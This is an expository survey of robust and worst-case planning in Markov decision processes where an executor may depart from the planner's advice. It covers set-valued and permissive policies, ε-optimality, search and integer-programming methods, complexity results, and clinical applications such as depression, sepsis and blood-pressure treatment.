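# Robust and worst-case planning in Markov decision processes when the planner does not control the executor

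## Planning for someone else to act

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. Researchers in operations research, control engineering and artificial intelligence use MDPs to work out how to treat a long illness, when to restock a shop or how to steer a robot. In the textbook version, one party works out the best action and takes it. In practice, the work is often split between a planner, which computes advice, permissions or a policy, and an executor, which determines the action that takes effect. The executor may be a person, a program or a device. For example, a hospital's treatment software is a planner, and the doctor who reads its suggestions is the executor. A robot's controller is also a planner, and its executor may be a worn motor that moves a little differently from what the controller ordered. Robust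 planning looks for advice or permissions that still give acceptable results across the range of things the executor might do. Worst-case planning judges advice or permissions by the most damaging thing the executor might do within that range.

People may follow advice only partly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed each of them either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by an AI system. The two groups' final portfolios differed by only about 37% as much as the recommendations did. Most people (81%) revised their first choice, nearly all of them towards the advice, but they moved only about halfway. Professionals can depart from advice even more. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*,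 cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a seller of car parts, where merchants overrode a forecasting tool 71.24% of the time and profitability fell by an average of 5.77%. But the overrides raised profits for products whose sales were still growing, presumably because the merchants knew things that the tool's historical data did not contain. An executor's freedom to depart from a plan can therefore improve results as well as harm them.

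### The ordinary problem

An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions, both finite here. At each step, the process is in some state $s$, someone takes an action $a$, which yields a reward $r(s,a)$, and the process moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. The state records where the robot is and whether mail is waiting, and the actions include moving and picking things up. Mail also arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, whatever the robot does, so the transition probabilities include these arrivals. The paper assumes that the agent controls which actions happen and when, even if it cannot be sure of their effects, and the rest of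 the standard theory depends on this assumption.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is its expected return:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

If the problem stops after a fixed number of steps, the sum is finite anyway and $\gamma$ can be 1.

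To compare single actions one needs the Q-value, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ from the next step on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s').$$

Write $V^*$ for the highest value that any policy can reach, and $Q^*$ for the matching Q-values. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\,Q^{*}(s,a)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\Big].$$

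The best achievable value of a state is what the best action earns now plus the discounted best value of wherever it leads. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action that attains this value.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the standard result that every finite discounted MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic (it names one action per state) and memoryless (it looks only at the present state). Policies that choose actions at random or use the history of states and actions can do no better. A random choice earns a weighted average of the Q-values of the actions it mixes, which never exceeds the largest of them. History doesn't help because the present state already fixes the odds of everything that comes next. In a problem with a deadline, the number of steps left matters too, so the usual approach is to give each stage its own copy of the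 states, which lets a memoryless policy take the stage into account.

### Where the theorem runs out

An optimal policy's guarantee applies only when the executor follows the policy. Otherwise, the return depends on what the executor actually does.

One consequence is that a plan's choices matter even in states the planner never expected to reach. In an example from Grand-Clément, one action at the start leads to a state with a steady, moderate reward, and the other leads to a fork. At the fork, the good choice ends well three times in four, and the bad choice ends badly three times in four. Any policy that takes the steady option is optimal from the start state, whatever it prescribes at the fork, because it never reaches the fork. Its return is 4.5 with $\gamma=0.9$. If the executor mistakenly takes the other action at the start and then follows the plan, the return is 4.05 when the plan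 prescribes the good choice at the fork and −4.05 when it prescribes the bad one.

A policy that solves the Bellman equation in every state, which Grand-Clément calls uniformly optimal, avoids this trap. But $V^*$ is still computed as if the executor will make no more mistakes. An action that is best under perfect execution may lead to a state where another mistake sharply reduces the return.

Sometimes the planner can repair the model instead. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, a 2026 paper, models the human with a probability distribution over the implemented action, given the recommended action and the context. One of its examples is a car that recommends an acceleration to its driver. A planner who knows this distribution can treat the executor as Boutilier and colleagues treat the mail, by including the human's choices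 in the transition probabilities and rewards. The result is an ordinary MDP whose actions are recommendations, so the theorem applies again. The problem is harder when the planner does not know the distribution or the executor has no stable one.

### Three kinds of policy

A deterministic policy gives one action for each situation, $\pi(s)=a$. A stochastic policy gives each action a fixed probability, $\pi(a\mid s)$. A set-valued policy gives a non-empty set of permitted actions $\Pi(s)$ and leaves the choice among them to the executor.

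The literature has several names for a policy that maps each state to a set of actions. Milani Fard and Pineau (2011), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, call it a "non-deterministic policy", which is easy to confuse with a stochastic policy. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, prefer "set-valued" because the map from states to sets is deterministic. Other papers use "permissive policy" or "multi-strategy".

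Both groups had doctors in mind. A doctor given a single command cannot act on information the model omits, such as a patient's dread of a certain side effect. Tang and colleagues point out that when the reward is survival, several doses of a drug may score almost the same but differ in ways that matter to the patient.

The difference between stochastic and set-valued policies is easy to miss, because under both of them the action can vary from one visit to the next. A stochastic policy fixes the odds, so it has one expected return. A set-valued policy fixes no odds at all. Its return depends on which compliant policy the executor follows, a compliant policy being any policy that uses only permitted actions. Even if one counts only the deterministic, memoryless ones, their number is the product of the sizes of the sets: ten states with two permitted actions each allow 1,024 of them. The planner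 therefore faces a range of values. The best-case value comes from the Bellman equation with the maximum taken over $\Pi(s)$ alone, and the worst-case value $W^{\Pi}$ replaces the maximum with a minimum:

$$W^{\Pi}(s)=\min_{a\in\Pi(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W^{\Pi}(s')\Big].$$

Milani Fard and Pineau compute the worst case by deleting the forbidden actions, flipping the sign of every reward and solving the result as an ordinary MDP. The optimal policy in this new MDP is the most harmful compliant policy in the original. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) confirms that an executor cannot do more harm than this by randomising or using memory of earlier steps.

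If a set-valued policy permits exactly those actions that attain the maximum in the Bellman equation in each state, its best and worst cases both equal $V^*$. Exact ties between actions are rare in practice, though, so a planner who wants to offer real choice usually has to permit slightly inferior actions.

A planner who wants a single value instead of a range can get one by guessing how the executor chooses. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) calls such a guess a choice function. For a single treatment decision, one of the choice functions it suggests is a uniformly random pick from the permitted set. The resulting value is a lower bound on the true one if the experts choose better than chance, but without that assumption the bound is not guaranteed.

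### A two-stage example

For example, suppose a process has two stages and no discounting. At each stage, action A earns 10 and action B earns 9, and the first choice does not affect the second stage. The planner requires an expected total of at least 19, measured from the start, and any rule that meets this requirement is acceptable. Since the maximum is 20, the planner can give up as much as 1 in expected total to give the executor a choice.

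| Permitted at stage 1 | Permitted at stage 2 | Best executor | Uniformly random executor | Worst executor |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A or B | A | 20 | 19.5 | 19 |
| A | A or B | 20 | 19.5 | 19 |
| A or B | A or B | 20 | 19 | 18 |

If the planner permits B at only one stage, whichever it is, the plan meets the requirement for every executor. If the planner permits B at both stages, the plan exactly meets the requirement if the executor picks at random, but fails if the executor picks B twice.

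The planner can easily lose the guarantee by testing each action separately, as though every other choice were optimal. B at the first stage followed by A gives 19, as does A followed by B. Both pass the test, so the planner permits both, and the guarantee no longer holds. Tang and colleagues explain that the test fails because $Q^*$ values each action as if optimal choices follow, while the permitted sets allow the executor to make worse ones. Milani Fard and Pineau give a similar example, in which two permission rules each stay within 5% of the optimum but their union does not, so there may be no single largest acceptable rule. In the two-stage example, the planner has to decide at which stage the executor would value the choice more, and the rewards don't help with that decision.

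The loss also grows with the number of stages. If B is permitted at every one of a hundred stages, the worst total is 900, compared with an optimum of 1,000, although no single choice reduces the total by more than 1.

If the executor picks B with probability $q_1$ at the first stage and $q_2$ at the second, the expected total is $20-q_1-q_2$, so keeping it at 19 or more requires $q_1+q_2\le 1$. A stochastic policy can set both probabilities to one half, which gives an expected total of exactly 19 if the executor follows them. A set-valued policy can only exclude B at a stage, which makes its probability zero, or allow B and leave the probability to the executor.

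Memory would help as well. If the planner permits B at the second stage only when the executor took A at the first, every compliant run totals at least 19, and the executor decides when to use the slack. The theorem that memory does not help is about finding an optimal policy, and it does not extend to giving the executor a choice of actions unless the planner includes the first action in the state.

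### What the planner can assume

Three assumptions about the executor recur in this literature. The most cautious is that the executor may make any permitted choice, however bad. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, design permission sets that meet their requirement whichever permitted choices the executor makes, even when the transition probabilities are uncertain. A milder assumption is that the executor deviates at random at a known rate. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suppose that the executor follows the advice with probability $\theta$, the adherence level, and otherwise follows a baseline policy. This is a special case of the conditional distribution in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*. The third assumption is an adversary with limited control. Tessler, Efroni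 and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study an adversary that takes over with probability $\alpha$, and another that blends its own action $\bar a$ into the intended action $a$, so that the system receives $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$. Blending makes sense for actions such as forces or steering angles. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a closely related model in which the adversary adds a disturbance of bounded size.

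In the two-stage example, these assumptions lead to different answers. If the executor may do anything permitted, the planner has to forbid B at one stage. Now suppose the planner cannot forbid anything and only advises A twice. If the executor's baseline is always B, the expected total is $18+2\theta$, which meets the requirement once $\theta$ reaches one half. An adversary that seizes control with probability $\alpha$ would also play B, giving $20-2\alpha$, which meets the requirement as long as $\alpha$ is at most one half. The two formulas agree when $\alpha=1-\theta$, but only because this baseline is the worst thing the executor could do. If the executor would have chosen A anyway, the total is 20 at every adherence level, while the adversarial model still gives $20-2\alpha$.

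## Sets of permitted actions with a worst-case guarantee

A planner leaves a choice to the executor because the executor may have information that is missing from the model. For the same reason, the planner can only guess how likely a doctor is to choose each permitted treatment. Milani Fard and Pineau therefore require the expected return to stay close to the optimum whichever permitted treatments the doctor chooses.

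The worst case can occur even when the executor means no harm, so planning for it is not overly cautious. A patient who dreads a certain side effect may turn down the top-scoring drug at every visit, and the milder drug may be the lowest-scoring permitted option each time. The losses then add up over the visits instead of averaging out. A worst-case limit covers this patient, as well as a careless doctor or one whose habits change after the plan is made.

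### Computing the worst case

The planner needs to know how much an action can cost when the executor is also free to choose badly later. The worst-case Q-value of an action is its expected return if the executor takes it now and then always makes the most damaging permitted choice:

$$Q^{\Pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\min_{a'\in\Pi(s')}Q^{\Pi}(s',a').$$

The smallest of these Q-values over $\Pi(s)$ is the worst-case value $W^{\Pi}(s)$ defined earlier.

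A few lines of algebra show why the planner can find them by solving the MDP with negated rewards and only the permitted actions. The optimal Q-values $\tilde Q$ of that MDP satisfy

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=-r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'\in\Pi(s')}\tilde Q(s',a').$$

Now multiply both sides by $-1$. The negative of a maximum is the minimum of the negatives, so

$$-\tilde Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\min_{a'\in\Pi(s')}\big(-\tilde Q(s',a')\big).$$

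This means that $-\tilde Q$ satisfies the equation for $Q^{\Pi}$, which has only one solution when $\gamma<1$, so $Q^{\Pi}=-\tilde Q$. In the two-stage example, if the planner permits B at both stages, the best total in the negated problem is $-18$, and the worst total in the original is 18.

### How much loss to accept

Milani Fard and Pineau call a set-valued policy ε-optimal if

$$W^{\Pi}(s)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,V^{*}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

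With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the executor is guaranteed at least 95% of the optimal value from every state. The definition makes sense only if $V^*$ is never negative.

In the two-stage example, the optimum at the second stage is 10, so the limit is 9.5. B earns only 9, so the planner has to bar it there. At the first stage the optimum is 20 and the limit is 19. B followed by A earns $9+10=19$, so the planner can permit B there. When the requirement covered only the total from the start, the planner could permit B at either stage. With a requirement at every state, it can permit B only at the first stage, because a loss of 1 is 5% of what remains at the start but 10% of what remains at the last stage.

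A planner could instead use an absolute margin and accept a loss of, say, 1 from any state. Tang and colleagues argue against this in medicine because the same loss is a small share of a healthy patient's expected return but may be most of a very sick patient's.

### Why there may be several largest sets

Permitting another action can never raise the worst-case value, because the executor can still make the old worst choice. So if a set-valued policy violates the requirement, every policy that contains it does too. The planner can start from an acceptable policy and keep adding actions until any further addition would violate the requirement. Milani Fard and Pineau call the result non-augmentable. It is only locally maximal, since adding actions in a different order might have produced a different policy.

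*MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies*, an earlier version of the work by Milani Fard and Pineau, gives the numbers for their example of two acceptable rules whose union fails. The reward is 0 or −3 in each of two consecutive states, and 100 or 99 in a third. With almost no discounting the optimum is 100, so at $\varepsilon=0.05$ the worst case must be at least 95. The planner can permit the 99 and one of the −3 options, which gives a worst case of 96. Permitting both −3 options as well as the 99 lowers the worst case to 93, which fails. The two solutions are equally large and differ only in the state where the executor may take the −3.

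A more cautious test always gives a unique answer. Milani Fard and Pineau's conservative rule permits an action if

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,(1-\varepsilon)V^{*}(s')\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)V^{*}(s).$$

Under this rule, the planner tests each action as if everything after it will return only $(1-\varepsilon)$ of the optimum, the least that ε-optimality tolerates. The planner therefore doesn't need to check what else it has permitted, but the rule often bars harmless actions. In the two-stage example, the rule bars B at the second stage, as before. It also bars B at the first stage, because $9+9.5=18.5$ is less than 19, even though the second stage permits only A and would lose nothing.

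Rearranging the inequality shows how strict the rule is:

$$V^{*}(s)-Q^{*}(s,a)\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,r(s,a).$$

The rule allows a loss proportional to the action's immediate reward. For B the allowed loss is about 0.47, but choosing B loses 1, so the rule excludes it. If the only reward is for survival at the end of treatment, every earlier action has an immediate reward of zero, and the rule permits only actions exactly tied for best. Tang and colleagues found nearly the same result in FrozenLake, a grid game where almost all the reward comes at the goal. On the 8×8 grid, the conservative rule permitted no alternatives to the optimal actions at the small tolerances they compared.

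### Searching for the largest set

Milani Fard and Pineau measure the executor's freedom by the total number of permitted actions, summed over all states. Their first method for maximising it is a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. The variable $x(s,a)$ is 1 if the planner permits action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $V(s)$ stands for the worst-case value. The program maximises

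$$\sum_s\mu(s)V(s)+(V_{\max}-V_{\min})\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)$$

subject to

$$V(s)\ge(1-\varepsilon)V^{*}(s),\qquad \sum_a x(s,a)\ge 1,$$

$$V(s)\le r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')+V_{\max}\big(1-x(s,a)\big).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, and $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are bounds on the return. The first constraint is ε-optimality, and the second requires at least one permitted action per state. In the third, the last term disappears if the planner permits the action, so $V(s)$ cannot exceed what that action yields in the worst case. If the planner forbids the action, the large constant $V_{\max}$ makes the inequality true automatically. Each extra permission adds $V_{\max}-V_{\min}$ to the objective, which outweighs any fall in the first sum, so the solution contains as many actions as the constraints allow.

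A general-purpose solver may have to try every combination of permissions. With 40 state-action pairs there are already about a trillion.

The second method is a tree search that starts with the conservative set and adds one action at a time, solving the negated MDP after each addition to find the new worst case. When an addition breaks the requirement, the search drops that set and every set containing it. Its running time grows roughly as $(|S||A|)^d$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $d$ is the largest number of actions it can add to the conservative set. On random test problems, both methods took exponentially longer as the problems grew, but the search time grew more slowly. A larger ε slowed the search because more sets met the requirement, but it made little difference to the integer program.

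If the process can never return to an earlier state, permitting an action affects only the values of earlier states. The search therefore needs to try only one new action per state, the best one not yet permitted.

Milani Fard and Pineau start the search from the conservative set because, they say, every non-augmentable policy contains it. However, their own example contradicts this at $\varepsilon=0.06$, where the worst case must be at least 94. The conservative set includes the 99. A policy that permits both −3 options and only the 100 has a worst case of exactly 94, and adding the 99 would break the limit. A search that starts with the 99 therefore never finds this policy.

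Here the policy that the search misses is no larger than the ones it finds, but in other cases it can be larger. Suppose three states in a row each offer a reward of 0 or −2, and a final state offers 100 or 95. The conservative set includes the 95, and adding even one −2 would then break the worst-case guarantee, so the search stops with one extra action. Leaving out the 95 would allow the planner to permit all three −2 options. The integer program would find this solution because it does not start from the conservative set.

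Milani Fard and Pineau suspected that the problem has no fast exact solution but could not prove it. Song and Marrero have since proved that maximising a weighted count of permissions is NP-hard when the model is uncertain, so no known method solves every case quickly.

### Treatments for depression

Milani Fard and Pineau tried the search on data from a clinical trial with over 4,000 patients, who received up to four treatments for depression in succession. The state consisted of the treatment step and the patient's score on a symptom questionnaire, divided into four bands. With 19 treatments, there were 304 state-action pairs. The reward was 1 if the patient achieved remission at any step and 0 otherwise, so a plan's value was the chance of remission. If the best plan gave a 70% chance, for example, $\varepsilon=0.02$ would guarantee at least 68.6% whichever permitted treatments the doctor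 chose.

The permitted treatments at the second step were as follows. A higher score means more severe depression.

| Score | Permitted at ε = 0 | Added at ε = 0.01 | Added at ε = 0.015 | Added at ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | Cognitive therapy | – | Sertraline | Bupropion; citalopram with buspirone |
| 9 to below 12 | Citalopram with bupropion | – | Citalopram with cognitive therapy | – |
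| 12 to below 16 | Venlafaxine | – | Citalopram with buspirone | Cognitive therapy |
| 16 to 27 | Cognitive therapy | Citalopram with cognitive therapy | – | – |

Over the four bands, the number of permitted treatments rises from 4 to 5, then 8, then 11. So, at least in the model, a doctor gains a real choice for a small loss. The search took 1.4 seconds at $\varepsilon=0$ and 118.7 seconds at $\varepsilon=0.02$. The integer program could not handle a problem of this size.

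The data cannot support such fine distinctions, however. Estimating a remission rate of 30% with a standard error of 2% of its value would take about 5,800 patients on a single treatment in a single state, more than the whole trial had. The guarantee holds for the estimated model, and the differences between the columns of the table are probably smaller than the errors in that model. In a test on random problems in the 2008 version of the work, noise in the rewards changed the permitted sets somewhat but not drastically, but the test does not show that the worst case stays within the limit.

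The planner also has to choose ε. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest showing doctors the whole table, so they can use a small ε when they want to rely on the software and a larger one when they trust their own judgement. If users are available for testing, the planner can instead tune the size of the sets to the results people get. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with 1,600 participants in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025).

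### Learning the sets from patient records

The methods so far need a model of the transition probabilities. Tang and colleagues removed that need in 2020 by learning the sets from recorded treatments. Their near-greedy rule permits the actions whose worst-case Q-value passes the limit:

$$\Pi(s)=\{a: Q^{\Pi}(s,a)\ge(1-\varepsilon)V^{*}(s)\}.$$

The rule is circular because the Q-values on the right depend on the sets on the left. If the process never returns to an earlier state and no reward is negative, the planner can resolve this by working backwards from the end. When it reaches a state, it has already computed the worst case for everything that follows. In the two-stage example, it would permit only A at the second stage and then both A and B at the first, which the conservative rule could not do.

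Working backwards can miss the largest sets, because actions permitted in late states may use up slack that would have allowed more actions earlier. On a chain of states with four actions each, the backward rule permitted an average of 2 actions per state at a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.03$, whereas the integer program permitted 2.25. The two methods tied at most other tolerances.

If the process can return to earlier states, the near-greedy rule may have no solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$. In one state the executor can finish and collect a reward of 1, or step back to a neighbouring state and return. If the planner forbids stepping back, then stepping back once and finishing on return would only delay the reward and be worth 0.81. This is above the limit of 0.8, so the rule permits stepping back. But once it is permitted, the worst executor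 steps back every time and never collects the reward. The value drops to 0, so the rule forbids stepping back. The policy that forbids stepping back is acceptable, but it does not satisfy the rule.

To learn from data, Tang and colleagues adapt temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate a little after each recorded step. Ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate for an action towards its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The new method uses the worst next action that currently passes the test, or the best next action if none passes. It also needs $V^*$, which ordinary Q-learning can supply. Tang and colleagues prove that the method converges when states never repeat and rewards are not negative. In tests with cycles, it usually converged for small ε and short horizons but became unstable otherwise.

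Tang and colleagues applied the method to the intensive-care records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had 750 health states and 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, half of the states had more than one permitted treatment, and patients in better health had more options on average. Many of the alternatives were neighbouring doses, but the method also classed very high doses as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients are so ill that the choice makes little difference. Another possibility is that the effect of the highest doses cannot be separated in these records from the condition of the patients who received them.

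The study did not really test the worst-case guarantee, because its estimates assume an executor who spreads 99% of the probability over the permitted treatments instead of always choosing the most harmful one. With one estimator, the permitted sets had a value of 84.3, compared with 91.6 for the estimated optimal policy. With another, the values were 89.7 and 92.2.

The choice of rewards also makes the 5% margin hard to interpret, because a relative margin depends on where the designer puts zero. Ignoring discounting, a patient with a 95% chance of survival has a value of 90, and 5% of that corresponds to 2.25 percentage points of survival. For a patient with a 60% chance, the value is 20 and the margin is only half a point. Below 50%, the value is negative and the margin is meaningless, so the algorithm uses the ordinary update in these states. If survival earned 1 and death 0, the first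 two margins would be 4.75 and 3 points.

Yazzourh and Moodie (2026), in *Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, limit the permitted loss to ε times the absolute value of the best estimate, so that the limit is never negative. Their method fits regressions to past patient data, starting with the last treatment and working backwards. It keeps every option within the limit only at the last treatment, then continues backwards with a separate regression for each, because doing this at every stage would make the number of candidate strategies grow exponentially.

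The result is a short list of complete treatment strategies. Each makes the best choices at the earlier stages given its own assumption about the final stage. This guarantee is weaker than Milani Fard and Pineau's because it doesn't limit the loss when a doctor switches between strategies during treatment. In a simulated cancer treatment with 5,000 test patients, the listed strategies did almost as well as the ordinary optimal one, even with ε as high as 0.9. Yazzourh and Moodie conclude that many strategies in this simulation are about equally good. The simulation therefore provides little evidence of how well the method limits losses when choices matter more.

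### When the model is uncertain

Milani Fard and Pineau mention that a planner might also offer several actions because there is too little data to tell which is best, but they leave this to future work. Marrero, Lavieri and colleagues (2021) build such sets in *Data-Driven Ranges of Near-Optimal Actions for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They simulate an estimated model many times and permit every action whose value does not differ significantly from that of the apparent best. They used this method to find ranges of blood pressure treatments for 16.72 million American adults aged 50 to 54.

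Statistical significance is a poor substitute for a limit on loss, though. With few simulated runs, even a harmful action may not differ significantly from the best one, and with enough runs a trivial difference becomes significant. The comparison also assumes that the executor chooses the best action at every later stage, so it does not cover repeated departures from the optimum.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues take a similar approach to single treatment decisions. They compute a confidence interval for each treatment's expected outcome and keep every treatment whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. The set then contains an optimal treatment with at least a chosen probability, a property called coverage. Coverage helps an executor who can recognise the best option but does not protect one who cannot, because a set of all treatments has perfect coverage even if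 some are very bad. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) extends coverage to sequences of decisions, with a target rate for missing good actions. It counts an action as good if its value, assuming optimal choices afterwards, is within a tolerance of the best, so losses from repeated choices can still add up.

Song and Marrero bring the two concerns together. They start with a set $\mathcal U$ of plausible models and require

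$$\max_{M\in\mathcal U}\big\{V^{*}_{M}(s)-W^{\Pi}_{M}(s)\big\}\le\Delta(s),$$

where $V^*_M$ and $W^{\Pi}_M$ are the optimal and worst-case values under model $M$, and $\Delta(s)$ is the largest acceptable loss from state $s$. Both values have to come from the same model. Suppose a patient's outlook is worth anywhere from 5 to 15 depending on the model, and the choice of treatment changes it by at most 1. Comparing the best outcome under the best model with the worst outcome under the worst model would suggest a loss of about 10, although no treatment choice can cost more than 1.

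Keeping the model the same on both sides makes the check much harder. When the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the others, even finding a model under which the loss exceeds the limit is NP-hard. Song and Marrero therefore compute upper bounds on the loss and add an action only if the bound stays within the limit. This test can reject acceptable actions, but any set that passes it is guaranteed to keep the loss within the limit under all the models considered.

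Song and Marrero tested their method on blood pressure treatment for about 32.0 million American adults who had more than one admissible option, with uncertain forecasts of blood pressure and cholesterol. The limit was 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or roughly 11 days in full health. The method could offer 93.6% of these adults a guaranteed choice. The worst choices within the guaranteed sets lost an average of 0.0067 quality-adjusted life-years, about two and a half days, compared with the best plan under the central forecast. When Song and Marrero ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, their construction met the limit for only 0.2% of the adults.

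## Finding the most permissive rule that meets a requirement

Engineers often start from a fixed requirement instead of a share of the optimal value. A robot may have to reach its goal in at most five moves on average, or a cloud service may have to start correctly with probability at least 99.9%. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) look for the rule that forbids as little as possible while guaranteeing that such a requirement is met.

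They had machines and software in mind more than doctors. While a system is running, an action may become unavailable, or a new constraint may make some actions preferable to others. An executor with several permitted actions can adapt without waiting for a new plan.

### Adding a hostile environment

The model is a turn-based stochastic game, which is an MDP where the executor picks the action in some states and the environment picks it in the others. Either way, the next state is still random. The environment covers anything the planner can neither control nor describe with probabilities, such as another robot crossing the path.

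In its basic form, a multi-strategy is a set-valued policy for the executor's states and places no limits on the environment. Dräger and colleagues call a multi-strategy sound if every compliant policy meets the requirement whatever the environment does. The requirement is a bound on the expected undiscounted total reward or cost from the initial state. This includes bounds on the probability of reaching a target, which equals the expected total reward when the only reward is 1 for arriving.

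Soundness is not much harder to check with the second player. In the worst case, the executor and the environment push the total in the same direction, so the planner can treat them as one opponent. Deleting the forbidden actions and letting this opponent choose in every state gives an ordinary MDP, much like the one Milani Fard and Pineau solve to find the worst case.

### Putting a price on forbidden actions

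In the two-stage example, the planner could permit B at either stage but not at both, and the rewards did not favor either stage. Dräger and colleagues let the planner state such a preference as a penalty $\psi(s,a)$ for forbidding action $a$ in state $s$. If the penalty for forbidding B is 1 at the first stage and 3 at the second, the best rule forbids it at the first stage and permits it at the second.

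A static penalty adds up the prices of all the forbidden actions:

$$\text{static penalty}=\sum_{s}\sum_{a\notin\Pi(s)}\psi(s,a).$$

If every penalty is 1, minimising this sum is the same as maximising the number of permitted actions, which is Milani Fard and Pineau's measure.

A dynamic penalty counts the weight of a restriction each time the executor reaches a state where it applies. It is the expected sum of these weights, under whichever compliant policy and environment make that sum largest. Suppose the planner forbids one action, with a weight of 1, in a state that the process visits once in every thousand runs. The static penalty is 1 and the dynamic penalty is 0.001. The dynamic penalty suits a planner who cares about how often the executor will encounter restrictions. However, a planner who minimizes it can remove all choice in rare emergencies while adding almost nothing to the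 penalty, unless the weights there are high.

Dräger and colleagues illustrate static penalties with a robot that moves between four locations. It can reach its goal by going south and then east, or east and then south. A second robot may obstruct an eastward move, which then sometimes fails. If the second robot causes as much delay as it can, the south-then-east route takes 3.5 moves on average and the east-then-south route takes 5. After going south, the first robot can also go north.

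Suppose the limit is 5 expected moves and each forbidden action adds a penalty of 1. Both routes meet the limit, so the planner can permit both directions at the start, but it has to forbid north, which gives a total penalty of 1. With a limit of 16 moves, Dräger and colleagues also permit north, and the penalty falls to 0.

The result for 16 moves depends on the paper's assumption that expected totals stay finite whatever the players do. If going north undid the move south, a compliant executor could go back and forth forever, and the planner would have to forbid one of the two moves no matter how high the limit was.

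A multi-strategy may also draw the permitted set at random, which can achieve a lower penalty than any fixed choice of sets. Suppose that at the start the rule permits both directions with probability 0.5, only south with probability 0.3 and only east with probability 0.2. A compliant executor then goes south between 30% and 80% of the time.

### Why the problem is hard

Dräger and colleagues prove that finding the best rule is NP-hard for either kind of penalty, whether the sets are fixed or random. They prove this by reducing the Knapsack problem to it. In the Knapsack problem, one must choose items with a total value of at least $V$ and a total weight of at most $W$.

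For fixed sets, the translated process starts by picking one of $n$ Knapsack items at random. In the state for item $i$, one action reaches the goal with probability $v_i$, the item's value, and the other returns to the same state. If the planner permits the second action, the worst executor repeats it forever and never reaches the goal. Forbidding it adds a penalty of $w_i$, the item's weight, and guarantees success with probability $v_i$ from that state. So a rule with a static penalty of at most $W$ can guarantee a success probability of $V/n$ exactly when the Knapsack problem has a solution.

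For example, suppose the items have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 and weights 6, 5 and 5, and the weight limit is 10. The first item has the most value per unit of weight, but it leaves no room for another. The other two fit together and have a total value of 1.0. The planner therefore can't just forbid actions in order of protection gained per unit of permissiveness lost.

With fixed sets the problem is also in NP, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. With random sets, the best upper bound Dräger and colleagues give is PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with moderate memory but possibly only in a very long time. The conditions are no longer linear, because they multiply the unknown probabilities of the sets by the unknown values of later states.

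Dräger and colleagues also show why a better bound would be hard to find. In one of their constructions, the executor passes through two states in a row, and the rule has to restrict it in both with probabilities whose product is at least $x_i$. The penalty is the sum of the two probabilities, which is smallest when each equals $\sqrt{x_i}$. Joining many such pairs turns the planner's problem into the question of whether a sum of square roots is at most a given number. This is hard to decide because the sum and the number can be extremely close. They describe finding a better complexity bound for this question as a long-standing open problem.

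The Knapsack proof does not apply to Milani Fard and Pineau's search for the largest ε-optimal policy. They require near-optimality in every state, so the planner would have to forbid the useless action for every item, leaving it no choices to make. They also give every action the same weight, and Knapsack is easy when all weights are equal.

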